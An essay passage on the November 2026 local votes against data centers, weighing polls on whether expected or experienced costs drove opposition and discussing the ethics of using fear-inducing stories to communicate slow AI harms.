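People have acted on one issue connected with AI, the construction of data centers, which house the computers AI runs on. On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on local measures to restrict them. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Overall, 77 percent of voters opposed data center development.

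Mahoney links the results to anger over utility bills, water use and pollution. Jamil Davis, who organizes voters in northern Florida, said people brought up utility bills and data centers almost every time he knocked on a door. This seems to fit Weber's forecast that people will act once a hazard harms them personally.

However, many of these voters were trying to stop data centers that had not been built. In Janesville, Wisconsin, the measure concerned a site where a developer had proposed an 11-building campus, according to Ballotpedia (2026). At least eight towns in Maine banned new data centers, seven of them temporarily, according to The Maine Monitor's *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections*. These voters may already have been paying higher electricity bills, but a bill doesn't show how much of an increase comes from data centers. People need some other source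 to make that connection, just as they do to link a heat wave to climate change.

Expected costs therefore probably mattered more than costs people had already suffered. Techstrong IT's *Survey data center opposition is rising quickly* (2026) describes a May poll in which nearly three-quarters of voters thought a nearby data center would raise local power prices. A proposal also ties these gradual costs to a specific place and date, much as a record of the winters when a lake froze made gradual warming appear as a visible break.

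Opinion also changed too quickly for personal experience to be the main cause. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who opposed new data centers in their area rose from 49 to 61 percent in about four months. Few people can have had a data center built near them in that time. News coverage and local campaigns are more likely explanations.

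The votes were not simply a protest against AI either. In the same survey, expectations of AI's effect on the country barely changed as opposition to data centers grew. Heavy AI users were much less likely than nonusers to expect a negative effect (29 versus 54 percent), but almost as likely to oppose a local data center (60 versus 64 percent).

Some opponents may simply have weighed the costs against the benefits. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about data centers, notes that residents often doubt that the few jobs justify the local costs. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked people who didn't support a local data center what tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, which suggests that many were open to a trade, but 22 percent said it would take more than $1 million, which suggests that some objected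 too strongly to bargain. The question was hypothetical, so the amounts are rough.

Acting was also unusually easy. People who were already voting in the midterms could answer one more question, about a decision their town had the power to make, whereas no town can vote to stop its doctors from losing skill. A vote that takes a few seconds is weak evidence that people felt urgency, but citizens had started more than half of the measures, which takes far more effort.

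Measures like these tend to appear where opposition is already strong, so the results overstate opposition elsewhere. But Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise* cites a Gallup poll in which 71 percent of Americans opposed data centers in their area. Opponents named water use, energy use and higher bills about equally often as reasons.

To separate experience from expectation, researchers could compare towns that have had a data center for several years with similar towns that face only a proposal. If experience matters more, residents of the towns with data centers should be more opposed, at least where the harms were as bad as they had feared.

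### Whether it is right to frighten people

Frightening people on purpose is open to an ethical objection even when the danger is real. A campaigner who does this may get the desired response without giving people good reasons for it, and may leave them more afraid than the evidence justifies.

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of harm from AI "regardless of how common they may be." They discuss the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot, and explain that such stories lead people to think these deaths are more common than they may be. Their advice therefore exploits a mistake they know people make.

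Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that software like theirs, which personalizes stories, could make an invented risk feel just as close as a real one. They told participants about the scenario beforehand and let them reject the AI's suggestions, but someone else could skip that disclosure. Personalization can also hurt people by accident. In one story, the software suggested calling an aunt who had died.

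The best reply comes from Weber's own argument. If people's feelings respond poorly to numbers, a campaign that uses only statistics leaves them less worried than they should be, so it is not neutral. Waiting until people experience the hazard themselves could mean waiting until the damage is done. On this view, it is acceptable to arouse fear if that brings people's worry closer to what the evidence supports. Campaigners would then have to tell true stories, explain how common such cases are, and suggest something useful to do.

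Weber also proposed methods that depend less on fear, such as teaching more people to work with statistics and having people consider the arguments for protecting the climate before the arguments against. In related experiments, people became much more willing to wait for a reward when they first listed reasons for waiting. Ordering the arguments this way is gentler than frightening people, but whoever chooses the order still influences the answer.

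The case for making people afraid is weaker for most slow harms from AI than for global warming, because nobody can yet say how much concern those harms deserve. A story about a patient whose doctor missed a cancer would be equally frightening whether AI had made such mistakes much more common or had no effect on them.
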